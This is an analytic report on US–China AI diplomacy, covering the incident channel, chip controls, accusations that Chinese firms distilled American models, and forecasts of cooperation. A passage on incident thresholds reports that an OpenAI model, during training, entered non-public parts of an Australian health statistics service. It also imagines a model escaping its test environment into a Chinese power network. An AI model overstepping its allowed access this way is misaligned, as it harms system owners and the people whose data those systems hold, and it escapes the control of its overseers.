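4. Did it accept outside checking? Partly. Foreigners can download and test open-weight Chinese models without permission, which is a result of company strategy and not of any agreement. They can't examine unreleased models or the regulator's assessments. Officials were also considering limits on exports of advanced models, according to press reports cited in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.
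5. Did the arrangement survive political crises? It is too early to say. The UN bodies have kept working despite American opposition, but no dispute over Taiwan has tested them, and WAICO is not yet in force.

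## US–China talks on AI and the contest over chips

The United States stays out of WAICO and opposes giving UN bodies authority over AI. Since American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, any limit on frontier AI would therefore depend on direct agreement between the two governments. Their officials have held only a few short meetings on AI since 2024. Over the same period, the American government has tried to keep the best chips out of China, which has been trying to end its dependence on them.

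### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department staff led the American side, and foreign ministry officials led the Chinese side. They issued no joint statement. The Americans reported raising concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese reported protesting against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

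On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in their own accounts of the meeting. They gave up little by making this promise, because the Pentagon had adopted the same policy in 2022 and there is no public sign that China's leaders planned to hand the decision to a machine. Outsiders cannot check whether either government keeps the promise, and it does not cover the more likely danger that faulty AI in a warning system could mislead the person who makes the decision.

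### Beijing, May 2026

The second Trump administration held no official AI dialogue with China in its first year. Interest in talks grew in spring 2026, after the American company Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, in the Stanford-based DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. This worry gave China a self-interested reason to talk, which is more dependable than goodwill.

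Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. The American list of results, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), leaves out AI. The decision to hold new talks on AI safety is known from press coverage, including Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two presidents also created a Board of Trade, but only for "non-sensitive goods". According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, this phrase kept chips, AI and export controls off the board's agenda.

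Commentators in both countries focused on what Washington stood to gain from the talks. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give the United States insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) thought that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Lee's account suggests that the Chinese government also wanted the talks.

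### Washington, September 2026

Officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Finance and trade officials led these talks, whereas diplomats and security officials had led the ones in Geneva. Bessent and He meet often, so they can keep the discussions going. But a trade dispute that stopped their meetings could also stop the AI talks, unless the two governments move AI to a separate forum.

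Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. At the White House the next day, he urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, still described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its account of the results late that night, and China published its own the next day. The American wording below comes from the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and, on misuse, from Foreign Minister Wang Yi's remarks in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

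| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |
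| Misuse | No matching promise | The leaders agreed to prevent misuse and abuse of AI jointly |

The difference between "by" and "in" matters because an American official could count a meeting held in October, or the leaders' summit, as the next exchange. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The disagreement over the term is harmless if his officials use it only as a new name for AI, but if they mean only the most powerful systems, the American channel covers fewer incidents than the Chinese one.

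The word "respect" may matter more. In May, the White House described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang explained that respect includes territorial integrity and each side's "core interests", a phrase Chinese officials regularly use about Taiwan. The September sentence is outside the passage on AI, but Chinese officials could cite it if they wanted to suspend the talks over Taiwan.

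The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. But a Beijing think-tank official quoted in the story saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relations.

### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

Bessent had pushed for the AI incident channel in the New York talks, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November he called it a direct way for each government to alert the other to serious incidents. It is still unclear who staffs the channel, what counts as an incident, and what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

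The choice of who staffs the channel affects both its speed and how well people understand the warnings sent through it. The Treasury negotiated the channel but does not test AI models. China could give the job to its foreign ministry, its internet regulator or its military, and each would have a different idea of what to pass on. An operator without technical knowledge could forward a warning but couldn't judge whether it was serious.

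The threshold for reporting incidents is harder to settle, as a case from June 2026 illustrates. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, during internal training and evaluation, had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington would clearly have reason to warn Beijing if the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, but it is less clear whether it should tell Beijing about a break-in to a third country's system. A report might help Chinese engineers watch for similar behaviour, but it would also reveal what the newest American models can do.

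The main danger after an alert is misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche warns in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, cited by EconoTimes, that one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American model escaped its test environment and entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States. A quick warning might convince them that nobody had ordered it, but a government that had ordered it could offer the same excuse. To be believed, the sender would have to include evidence, such as the servers and methods the model had used, which the model's developer might want to keep secret. Neither government has announced what an alert must contain, or whether the recipient should refrain from retaliating while it checks the claim.

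Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. These would at least show whether the communication line works before anyone needs it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese officials had listed neither subject in their public summary.

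Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Chinese officials presented this as Xi's view and reported no agreement on military AI.

The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then gave two narrower versions, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The broadest version would forbid a drone to choose its own target, while the narrowest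 would allow it once a human had ordered the operation.

China's silence doesn't prove that Bessent exaggerated. Chinese diplomats have long said that humans must control weapons, so Xi could easily have agreed in conversation. Officials may have left the understanding out because they hadn't settled the wording or because they considered it nothing new. But only one side has described it, in three versions, so it is much weaker than the sentence both governments published after Lima. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

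It is also unclear whether the dialogue's promised exchange took place. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session separate from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Chips and rented computing power

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the best ones come from American designers such as Nvidia. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. American officials argue that the restrictions keep computing power from China's military and preserve the American lead. Chinese officials call them an abuse of national security and an attempt to hold back China's development.

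The United States has loosened its chip limits as well as tightened them. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese buyers. Chinese officials then held up the purchases. According to Lee, Chinese AI firms wanted the chips, but security officials feared that buying them would deepen China's dependence on the United States. In November 2026, Bessent still reported few Chinese orders and thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

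On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, with measures that also cover chips in data centres outside China. Export controls had mostly governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company could rent chips in another country and train a model there without importing anything. This gap is hard to close because data centre operators have to know who their customers really are, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a broker.

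China did not cancel the summit over the new measures, which is some evidence that the talks can withstand rivalry over chips, although it also wanted to host a successful Pacific summit and extend the trade truce. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded in May that Beijing sought to forestall new tariffs and export controls and to buy time. If so, the November measures were a setback, but cancelling the summit would have made further measures more likely.

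Kastner and colleagues' bargaining theory suggests that China would demand relief from chip controls in return for cooperating on AI safety. So far it has agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel without publicly obtaining any relief. China gave up almost nothing by agreeing to these, so they are a weak test of the theory. The H200 episode suggests that access to second-tier chips would give China little reason to cooperate in any later bargain. Chinese leaders might value the newest chips, or the machines to make their own, much more.

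### Accusations of copying

American companies and officials also accuse Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The copy never matches the original exactly, but it can acquire much of the original's skill at a fraction of the cost. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of use.

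In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders can't check the accusation without Anthropic's records of who used its models and how.

The best chip policy depends partly on how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. If distillation explains most of their recent progress, tighter chip controls would slow them less than Washington hopes, because distillation takes less computing power than original research. If Chinese engineers achieved most of that progress themselves, controls on distillation would help little. Neither government has published evidence that would settle the question.

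Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the September agenda, but it is not among the eight results that China published. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking does little to address distillation, because distillation usually involves asking a model questions through ordinary accounts, and a private firm can do it without help from the state.

### Why neither signed the military declaration

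At a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible military use of AI, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. China and the United States did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Both had supported the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States supported the final text and China did not.

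Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation in Spain, said that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that countries should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". He wanted the UN to lead and any standards to be based on broad consensus. He added that China would continue to develop military AI but would not join an arms race.

Geopolitechs summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*. Jin thinks the United States refused to protect its lead, keep its freedom to deploy new systems, and avoid writing rules with China. He thinks China refused because the wording was vague and could lock in the Western advantage, and because a country that is catching up needs room to develop its own weapons. He describes the American motives harshly and the Chinese ones kindly, but the two sets of motives are nearly the same, since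 neither government wants a text that might limit its forces.

Jin also gives a reason that applies to both. Military AI is secret, so no state could check whether the others were following the rules, and each would fear being the only one to obey. The understanding Bessent described has the same weakness.

### What each government says it wants

Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argued in November that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

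Wang told American visitors on 23 October that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to govern AI well, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He said the two countries should discuss rules and standards for the whole world together.

The American argument does not address accidents with American models, such as the break-in to the Australian service. A lead over China may protect Americans from Chinese models, but hurrying to stay ahead could make these accidents more likely. The Chinese argument is convenient for a country that is behind, because common rules would probably slow the leader more. Wang did not say what China would give up. Lee reports that Chinese leaders also see AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead, so they are likely to pursue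 safety rules and faster deployment at the same time.

The two governments therefore differ more in what they say about rules than in how they treat their own developers, since both want those developers to move fast. The difference in rhetoric would become one of practice if China offered to limit its own frontier models in exchange for an equivalent American limit. Neither government has publicly made such an offer, and the United States would have more to lose from one.

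### Scientists who kept meeting

Researchers and former officials from the two countries kept talking through the long gap between Geneva and New York. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the international relations researcher Yaqi Li, describes several of these unofficial exchanges.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and have held twelve rounds. In August 2024 they published a glossary of American and Chinese definitions side by side, which they updated in January 2026. The glossary is useful groundwork for an incident channel, whose operators will need to know what the other side means by its terms.

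Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought leading scientists together five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both countries named five "red lines" that developers should not cross, including AI that copies itself without human approval and AI that helps make weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed models that deceive their users. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, has also worked on research with the Carnegie Endowment. In March 2026, scholars at Fudan University worked with the Safe AI Forum, an American group that convenes the scientists' dialogues, to compare the two countries' rules on frontier AI.

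Li gives three reasons why unofficial AI exchanges survived when official ones didn't. The technical risks threaten both countries, AI had no established international scientific body like those for climate and health, and the researchers know one another personally. The first reason is weak because climate change and pandemics also threaten both countries. Li's comparison is also uneven because it sets unofficial AI meetings against official climate talks, even though climate scientists kept working together too.

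Private funding and low stakes help explain why unofficial dialogues on AI have continued. Private foundations paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so neither government could end it by cutting a budget. By contrast, the American defence department ended its support for the unofficial nuclear dialogue in 2019. Scientists at these meetings also have no power to limit what their governments do, which makes the meetings easier for governments to tolerate. Chinese participants often work for institutions close to the state and could hardly have kept attending if the authorities had objected, so their attendance is modest evidence that the Chinese government wanted to keep a connection.

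Few results of these exchanges reach policy. Li notes that there is no procedure for adopting the glossary's definitions in American government standards, and that the American experts who attend the dialogues mostly belong to different professional circles from those who advise Congress. The Chinese experts are closer to their government, but foreigners can't always tell whether they are giving their own views or official ones. Li also doubted that the Trump administration would agree to any official framework for AI cooperation, but within months it agreed to one. Scientists had prepared ideas for official cooperation, but public accounts don't show how far the negotiators used them.

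### The five questions

1. Did China join? Yes. It took part in the Geneva talks and agreed to the 2026 dialogue and the incident channel. Like the United States, it did not sign the 2026 declaration on military AI.
2. Did it try to change the rules? Partly. There are hardly any rules between the two governments to change. China has used the talks to protest against American technology controls and wants any wider rules to be global.
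3. Did it keep its promises? It is too early to say. Nobody outside can see whether humans control its nuclear decisions, and neither government has shown that the incident channel works.
4. Did it accept outside checking? No. Neither country has agreed to any inspection or exchange of evidence, so each has only the other's word.
5. Did the arrangement survive political crises? Partly. The official dialogue lapsed after one round in 2024 and resumed 28 months later under a different American president. The new one survived the chip measures of November 2026, but no crisis over Taiwan has tested it. The unofficial exchanges continued throughout.

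## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table gives the answers to the five questions for all nine cases. A dagger (†) marks an answer where a reasonable reader could reach a different one.

| Regime | Joined? | Tried to change the rules? | Kept its promises? | Accepted outside checking? | Survived crises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Yes | Partly † | Partly | Partly | Yes |
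| Internet governance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 2015 hacking agreement | Yes | No | Partly † | No | No |
| Climate | Yes | Partly | Partly † | Partly | Partly |
| Ozone (CFC-11) | Yes | Partly | Partly † | Yes † | Yes |
| Emergency warnings | Yes | Partly | Partly † | Partly | Partly |
| Nuclear arms control | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly † | Partly |
| AI at the UN and in Shanghai | Yes | Partly † | Too early | Partly | Too early |
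| US–China talks on AI | Yes | Partly | Too early | No | Partly |

The disputes are mostly about whether China kept its promises. If the American charges against APT10 are true, the answer on hacking is no. A reader who thinks Covid-19 outweighs the prompt report of H7N9 would also answer no on emergency warnings. On climate, a reader could answer yes, because the target China missed in 2025 was in its domestic five-year plan, and it has met the international emissions pledges that have come due. Analysts who worry about Chinese ambitions at the ITU, or who see WAICO as a rival to the UN, would answer yes on rule-changing for standards and AI. The "partly" for nuclear checking is based on civilian plants and satellite images, so a reader who cares only about warheads would answer no.

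### How the CFC-11 row came out

For the Montreal Protocol, "yes" is a fairer answer than "partly". China joined four years after governments agreed the treaty, but it later accepted the controls it had resisted. The fund it demanded before joining was a large change to the rules, but governments adopted it by ordinary amendment, and it helped the treaty work.

Whether China kept its promises is harder to judge, but the answer is "partly". About five years of illegal production looks like a persistent breach of a central commitment, which would make the answer "no". But the known culprits were private firms. Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* quotes Hu Min, a consultant, who called the production a one-off incident that showed the need for tougher law enforcement. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*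 reports that the other governments brought the Multilateral Fund into their review of the problem at their 2018 meeting, which opened the way to financial penalties as well as extra help. Emissions had fallen back by 2019, so the breach counts as corrected. The unexplained HFC-23 emissions rule out a "yes".

The "yes" on checking rests on the stations in South Korea and Japan. China also had to explain its monitoring and enforcement to the fund's executive committee, which discussed them at length, according to a statement published by UNEP. The dagger is there because the checking was possible mostly due to the stations' location. A Chinese industry association quoted by Hou welcomed long-term monitoring by foreign scientists while disputing their estimates, but it gave up little by welcoming monitoring that nobody in China could prevent.

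The "yes" on surviving crises is only limited reassurance. China did not include ozone in the countermeasures it announced over Taiwan in August 2022, so nobody knows what would happen if Beijing tried to use ozone cooperation as leverage.

### Five patterns and the cases that fit them worst

China joined eight of the nine regimes outright. Nuclear arms control fits this pattern worst, because China belongs to the main treaty but refuses any cap on its own warheads. None of the other regimes would impose a comparable limit on its forces. The pattern is weaker outside these cases. Stephen and Scherzinger (2026), in *Is China Building a Rival International Order and How Would We Know?*, counted 1,136 intergovernmental organisations created since 1990, in data ending in 2017. China belonged to 13.4 per cent of them, the United States to 17.0 per cent and France to 26.1 per cent. Many of these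 bodies are regional, so no country joins most of them, but China does not join indiscriminately.

It is harder to test whether China tries to move authority to governments, because governments already ran most of these regimes. China does try persistently in internet governance, and it wants the UN to lead on AI. Johnston's *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019) describes the same preference across several fields. The strongest counterexample is 3GPP, which companies run. Chinese firms have competed there for two decades without asking governments to take over. The Chinese government seems content to let companies run a regime when Chinese companies do well in it and the regime does not affect the government's control of information.

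The column on promises doesn't show whether China complies better where outsiders can see a breach, because every entry in it is "partly" or "too early". The CFC-11 case supports the idea, but carbon tetrachloride (CCl4), the raw material for CFC-11, fits it badly. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* uses about 12,000 air samples from two sites inside China to estimate emissions of 7,600 tonnes a year, plus or minus 1,700. Governments had agreed that the uses that release this gas would end by 2010. Some of the emissions may be lawful, because factories are still allowed to use the gas as a raw material, but the sources have not gone away since scientists began to measure them. American crews saw every dangerous intercept in the air, yet the intercepts continued until Xi and Biden met in late 2023. Visibility seems to help when outsiders complain loudly and the leadership gives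 up little by fixing the problem.

Secrecy makes cheating easier for any state. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the Soviet Union ran a germ-weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff after signing the treaty that banned it. The treaty had no inspectors, and the world learned of the programme only when scientists defected.

China's resistance to inspectors on security matters is the best-supported pattern, with evidence from the hacking, nuclear and AI talks. Yet China accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets another member demand an inspection at about 12 hours' notice that the inspected state can't refuse, though no government has used that power against China. Neither the convention nor the border inspections China agreed with Russia and its Central Asian neighbours cover its nuclear deterrent, so China probably objects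 to inspectors who could learn what an enemy would need to defeat that deterrent. China has also refused scrutiny on grounds other than security, as when it rejected an audit of Wuhan's laboratories.

All the meetings that China stopped attending over Taiwan were between officials. They covered climate, military encounters, nuclear weapons and internet names. China never left a treaty over Taiwan, and its engineers and ozone scientists kept working with foreigners throughout. China also suspended a cyber working group because of the American indictments of 2014, so Taiwan is not the only trigger.

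On joining, rule-changing and promises, the questions taken from Johnston's indicators, the cases differ less than his idea of several orders would suggest. They differ much more on checking and survival. Some of the similarity comes from the scoring, because "partly" covers both a late report to the WHO and the sale of reactors to Pakistan.

### Which theory predicts more rows

Weiss and Wallace attribute China's conduct to domestic politics, while Kastner, Pearson and Rector attribute it to China's bargaining position. The two AI cases are too recent to test either theory, which leaves seven cases to test them against.

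| Regime | Domestic politics | Bargaining position |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Fits: a retreat on WAPI, then uneven compliance | Fits: China had no working alternative to Wi-Fi |
| Internet governance | Fits: a long fight over control of information | Half: explains the engineering, not the UN campaign |
| 2015 hacking agreement | Fits: army, spies and contractors behaved differently | Half: explains the concession, not the compliance |
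| Climate | Half: explains coal policy, not foreign review | Fits: withheld agreement, then better terms |
| Ozone | Fits: divided ministries and badly supervised firms | Half: explains the price of joining, not the hidden factories |
| Emergency warnings | Fits: local concealment, and hotlines cut over Taiwan | Misses: predicts investment in hotlines |
| Nuclear arms control | Fits: no concessions on the arsenal, lax control of exports | Half: explains joining the NPT, not the refusal to discuss a ceiling |

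Domestic politics predicts more rows than bargaining does, but the comparison is not quite fair because both theories grew partly out of these cases. Weiss and Wallace illustrated the domestic politics theory with climate, internet governance and arms control. *China's Strategic Multilateralism*, the book-length version of the bargaining theory, has chapters on nuclear non-proliferation, which it mostly classes as "accept", and on climate, which it describes as going "from hold-up to invest". Without those rows, domestic politics still fits all four that remain, while bargaining fits one, partly fits two and misses one.

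The domestic theory is also easier to confirm. It predicts uneven compliance when interests are divided, and Chinese interests are divided on almost everything, so it will nearly always fit cases where compliance is rated "partly". Bargaining better predicts whether China will join a regime and what it will ask for, as with the ozone fund, while domestic politics better predicts what happens after it signs.

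The nine cases do not settle whether China is a status-quo power. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) examined 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and concluded that it is, with limited aims concerning its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) responded in the same journal. The cases fit Kang and colleagues' view, since China resists most where sovereignty is at stake, but they also fit Doshi's view that China is a patient challenger. The best evidence against Doshi's view would be burdensome promises that China kept under outside inspection. The only case in the table that comes close is ozone, where other countries helped to pay.

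### Objections to forecasting from this record

The nine cases are not a random sample. Each resembles some problem in AI safety, and compliance can be judged only where China has accepted a commitment. Johnston names two fields that would make the record look worse: the law of the sea, where China's claims in the South China Sea break the rules, and civil and political rights, where he finds it least supportive. Stephen and Scherzinger avoid this selection problem by studying all 93 institutions they identified as having China among their founders between 1990 and 2024. China was one founder among several in 50 of them and the sole leader in 16, mostly in the Xi era. They also find that China and the United States have stopped founding institutions together. WAICO is the only China-led regime among the nine cases, so the record is a poor guide to how China behaves when it writes the rules.

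A more powerful and more centralised China may also behave differently from the one that joined most of these regimes. *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Contemporary China*, raises this worry in its title. Greater strength improves China's alternatives to an agreement, which under the bargaining theory means higher demands. Centralisation could help or hinder cooperation. It probably helped Beijing to shut down the CFC-11 producers quickly, but it leaves fewer people able to argue for a compromise, and it did not stop Wuhan's officials from hiding cases. It makes sense to give more weight to China's record since about 2012, which is also mixed and includes the hacking promise, Paris, the CFC-11 crackdown and Covid-19.

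I think the most serious objection is that AI has far more military value than foam gases. The nuclear case therefore deserves more weight than the ozone case wherever an agreement would reveal or limit military capability. The other cases still matter because AI is also a commercial technology with standards and accidents. Chemicals also have both military and commercial uses, and governments let inspectors into chemical factories, but those governments had already decided to give up chemical weapons. No major power has decided to give up military AI.

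Chinese conduct also depends partly on American conduct. Cooley and colleagues argue that when a leading power turns against its own order, other states may start providing substitutes for what it used to supply. Ng (2026), in *Sino-centric Multilateralism*, finds that China has not replaced the United States since Washington began withdrawing from agreements in 2025, although it is building deep relations of its own. A forecast of Chinese behaviour therefore depends on American policy, which has changed direction with each of the last three changes of president.

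### The same questions about the United States

1. Did it join? Partly. It helped to create most of these regimes, but it has left the Paris Agreement twice and the WHO once, and it has not ratified the test ban.
2. Did it try to change the rules? Partly. It persuaded nuclear exporters to make an exception for India, and it opposes giving UN bodies authority over AI.
3. Did it keep its promises? Partly. It left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. On the other hand, it said it would observe New START's limits after Russia suspended the treaty.
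4. Did it accept outside checking? Partly. It let Russian inspectors visit nuclear forces at short notice, which China has never allowed anyone to do. In 2001 it rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.
5. Did the arrangements survive political crises? Partly. The ozone and standards work continued, while climate cooperation lapsed twice after elections.

China's nuclear row has the same five answers as the US row, but the two countries fail in different ways. China rarely leaves a regime, but it keeps outsiders away from what matters most to it. The United States has accepted far more intrusive checks but has then withdrawn from agreements, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the other side's conduct.

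The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. According to Wasil and colleagues, American officials gave two reasons for rejecting inspections. An ambassador complained that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", and the government feared that inspections would expose companies' proprietary information. Stricter inspections would address the first concern but worsen the second, so it is hard to say what plan would have satisfied Washington. Chinese officials also cite the need to protect secrets when they refuse inspectors.

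## Forms of AI safety cooperation, from most to least likely

Each form of cooperation in the table has a test, so that people can later tell whether the forecast came true. The deadline for every test is the end of 2028. The next American president takes office three weeks later, and estimates for later dates would depend largely on who wins the election.

Each percentage starts from how often something similar happened in the nine cases, or in AI diplomacy since 2023, and is then adjusted for what is different this time. Estimates in the middle of the table could easily be off by fifteen points. A crisis over Taiwan would lower almost all of the estimates, and an AI accident that frightened both leaderships would raise them.

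| Form of cooperation | What would count by the end of 2028 | Closest cases | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Both governments endorse another text on AI risks | Bletchley, Lima | 95% |
| Common technical standards | ISO and IEC publish another standard on AI testing or risk, and China adopts it | 5G, ISO/IEC 42001 | 80% |
| Incident alerts | Both governments staff the channel and exchange test messages | Disease reporting, hotlines | 75% |
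| Exchange of testing methods | Officials swap written methods for testing models before release | Nuclear laboratory exchanges | 60% |
| Action against criminals and terrorists | Both publish the same promise to keep powerful models from them | UN cybercrime treaty, nuclear security | 40% |
| Human control of military decisions | Both publish a promise that goes beyond nuclear weapons | Lima, A Coruña | 30% |
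| Agreed danger thresholds | Both accept one list of abilities that would require a developer to stop | Seoul statement, warhead limits | 10% |
| Verified limits on training | A limit is in force and foreigners check it | New START, CFC-11 | 2% |

### Shared principles, and two views of their worth

The United States and China both endorsed texts on AI's risks in 2023 (Bletchley), 2024 (Lima) and 2026 (the September summit). If the chance of a new text in any year is three in four, the chance of at least one in two years is about 95 per cent. China signs such texts readily. Trump's officials are more likely to object, although Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026).

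MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements since 2017 as evidence that China wants to coordinate. MIRI is a Californian research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The memo quotes Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who in 2025 compared reckless AI competition to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Newer evidence comes from *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, which warned on 16 November 2026 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest such language in an outlet that authoritative.

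The consistency of these statements carries some weight, and *Qiushi* is written for Party officials, so its warning was not just for foreigners. But neither the officials in MIRI's memo nor the *Qiushi* article offers to slow Chinese development or admit foreign inspectors. The starkest warnings in the memo come from scientists such as Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, who don't make policy. The memo also leaves out what China declined to sign, such as the Seoul statement.

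The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed AI talks before Trump's May visit to Beijing but advised him to sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* bases this advice on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, and the other navies had planned their fleets around it when Japan withdrew in 1934. The Soviet Union secretly broke the second, the ban on biological weapons. The institute argues that when cheating is hard to detect, an agreement handicaps whoever honours it.

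The naval example is weaker than it looks, because Japan had to give two years' notice and the other powers could see its shipyards. The Soviet example is strong, but that treaty had no inspectors. R Street still favours hotlines, voluntary norms and a search for consensus on military AI, which cover much of the upper part of the table, and MIRI's memo does not argue against them. The two disagree mainly about binding limits, and that dispute depends on whether anyone could check compliance.

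### Standards, and where the two countries' documents overlap

Technical standards don't require agreement between leaders. American and Chinese experts already sit on the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and China adopted the committee's best-known standard the year after it was published. Drafting is slow, so only work already under way is likely to finish by 2028, which keeps the estimate at 80 per cent.

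Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. They collected 44 policy documents and company papers, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy each discussed, and two researchers then rated how far the countries agreed:

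- **Strong overlap:** telling users how a system works, reliability, using AI to improve safety, and consulting industry and academia.
- **Moderate overlap:** robustness, bias, dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, registration and watermarks.
- **Weak overlap:** privacy, risk assessments, disclosure, liability, and controls on inputs such as computing power.

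The "moderate" rating on dangerous capabilities doesn't reflect a difference between the Chinese and American approaches. CAICT, a Chinese state institute, tested whether models gave out information on hazardous chemicals, but classified this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The question in Biden's 2023 executive order was how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon-maker could already do.

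American policy has probably moved away from the overlap that Siddiqui and colleagues found, while Chinese policy has moved towards it. Of the study's 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. The Chinese government has published three versions of its AI safety framework since the study's documents were collected in April 2024.

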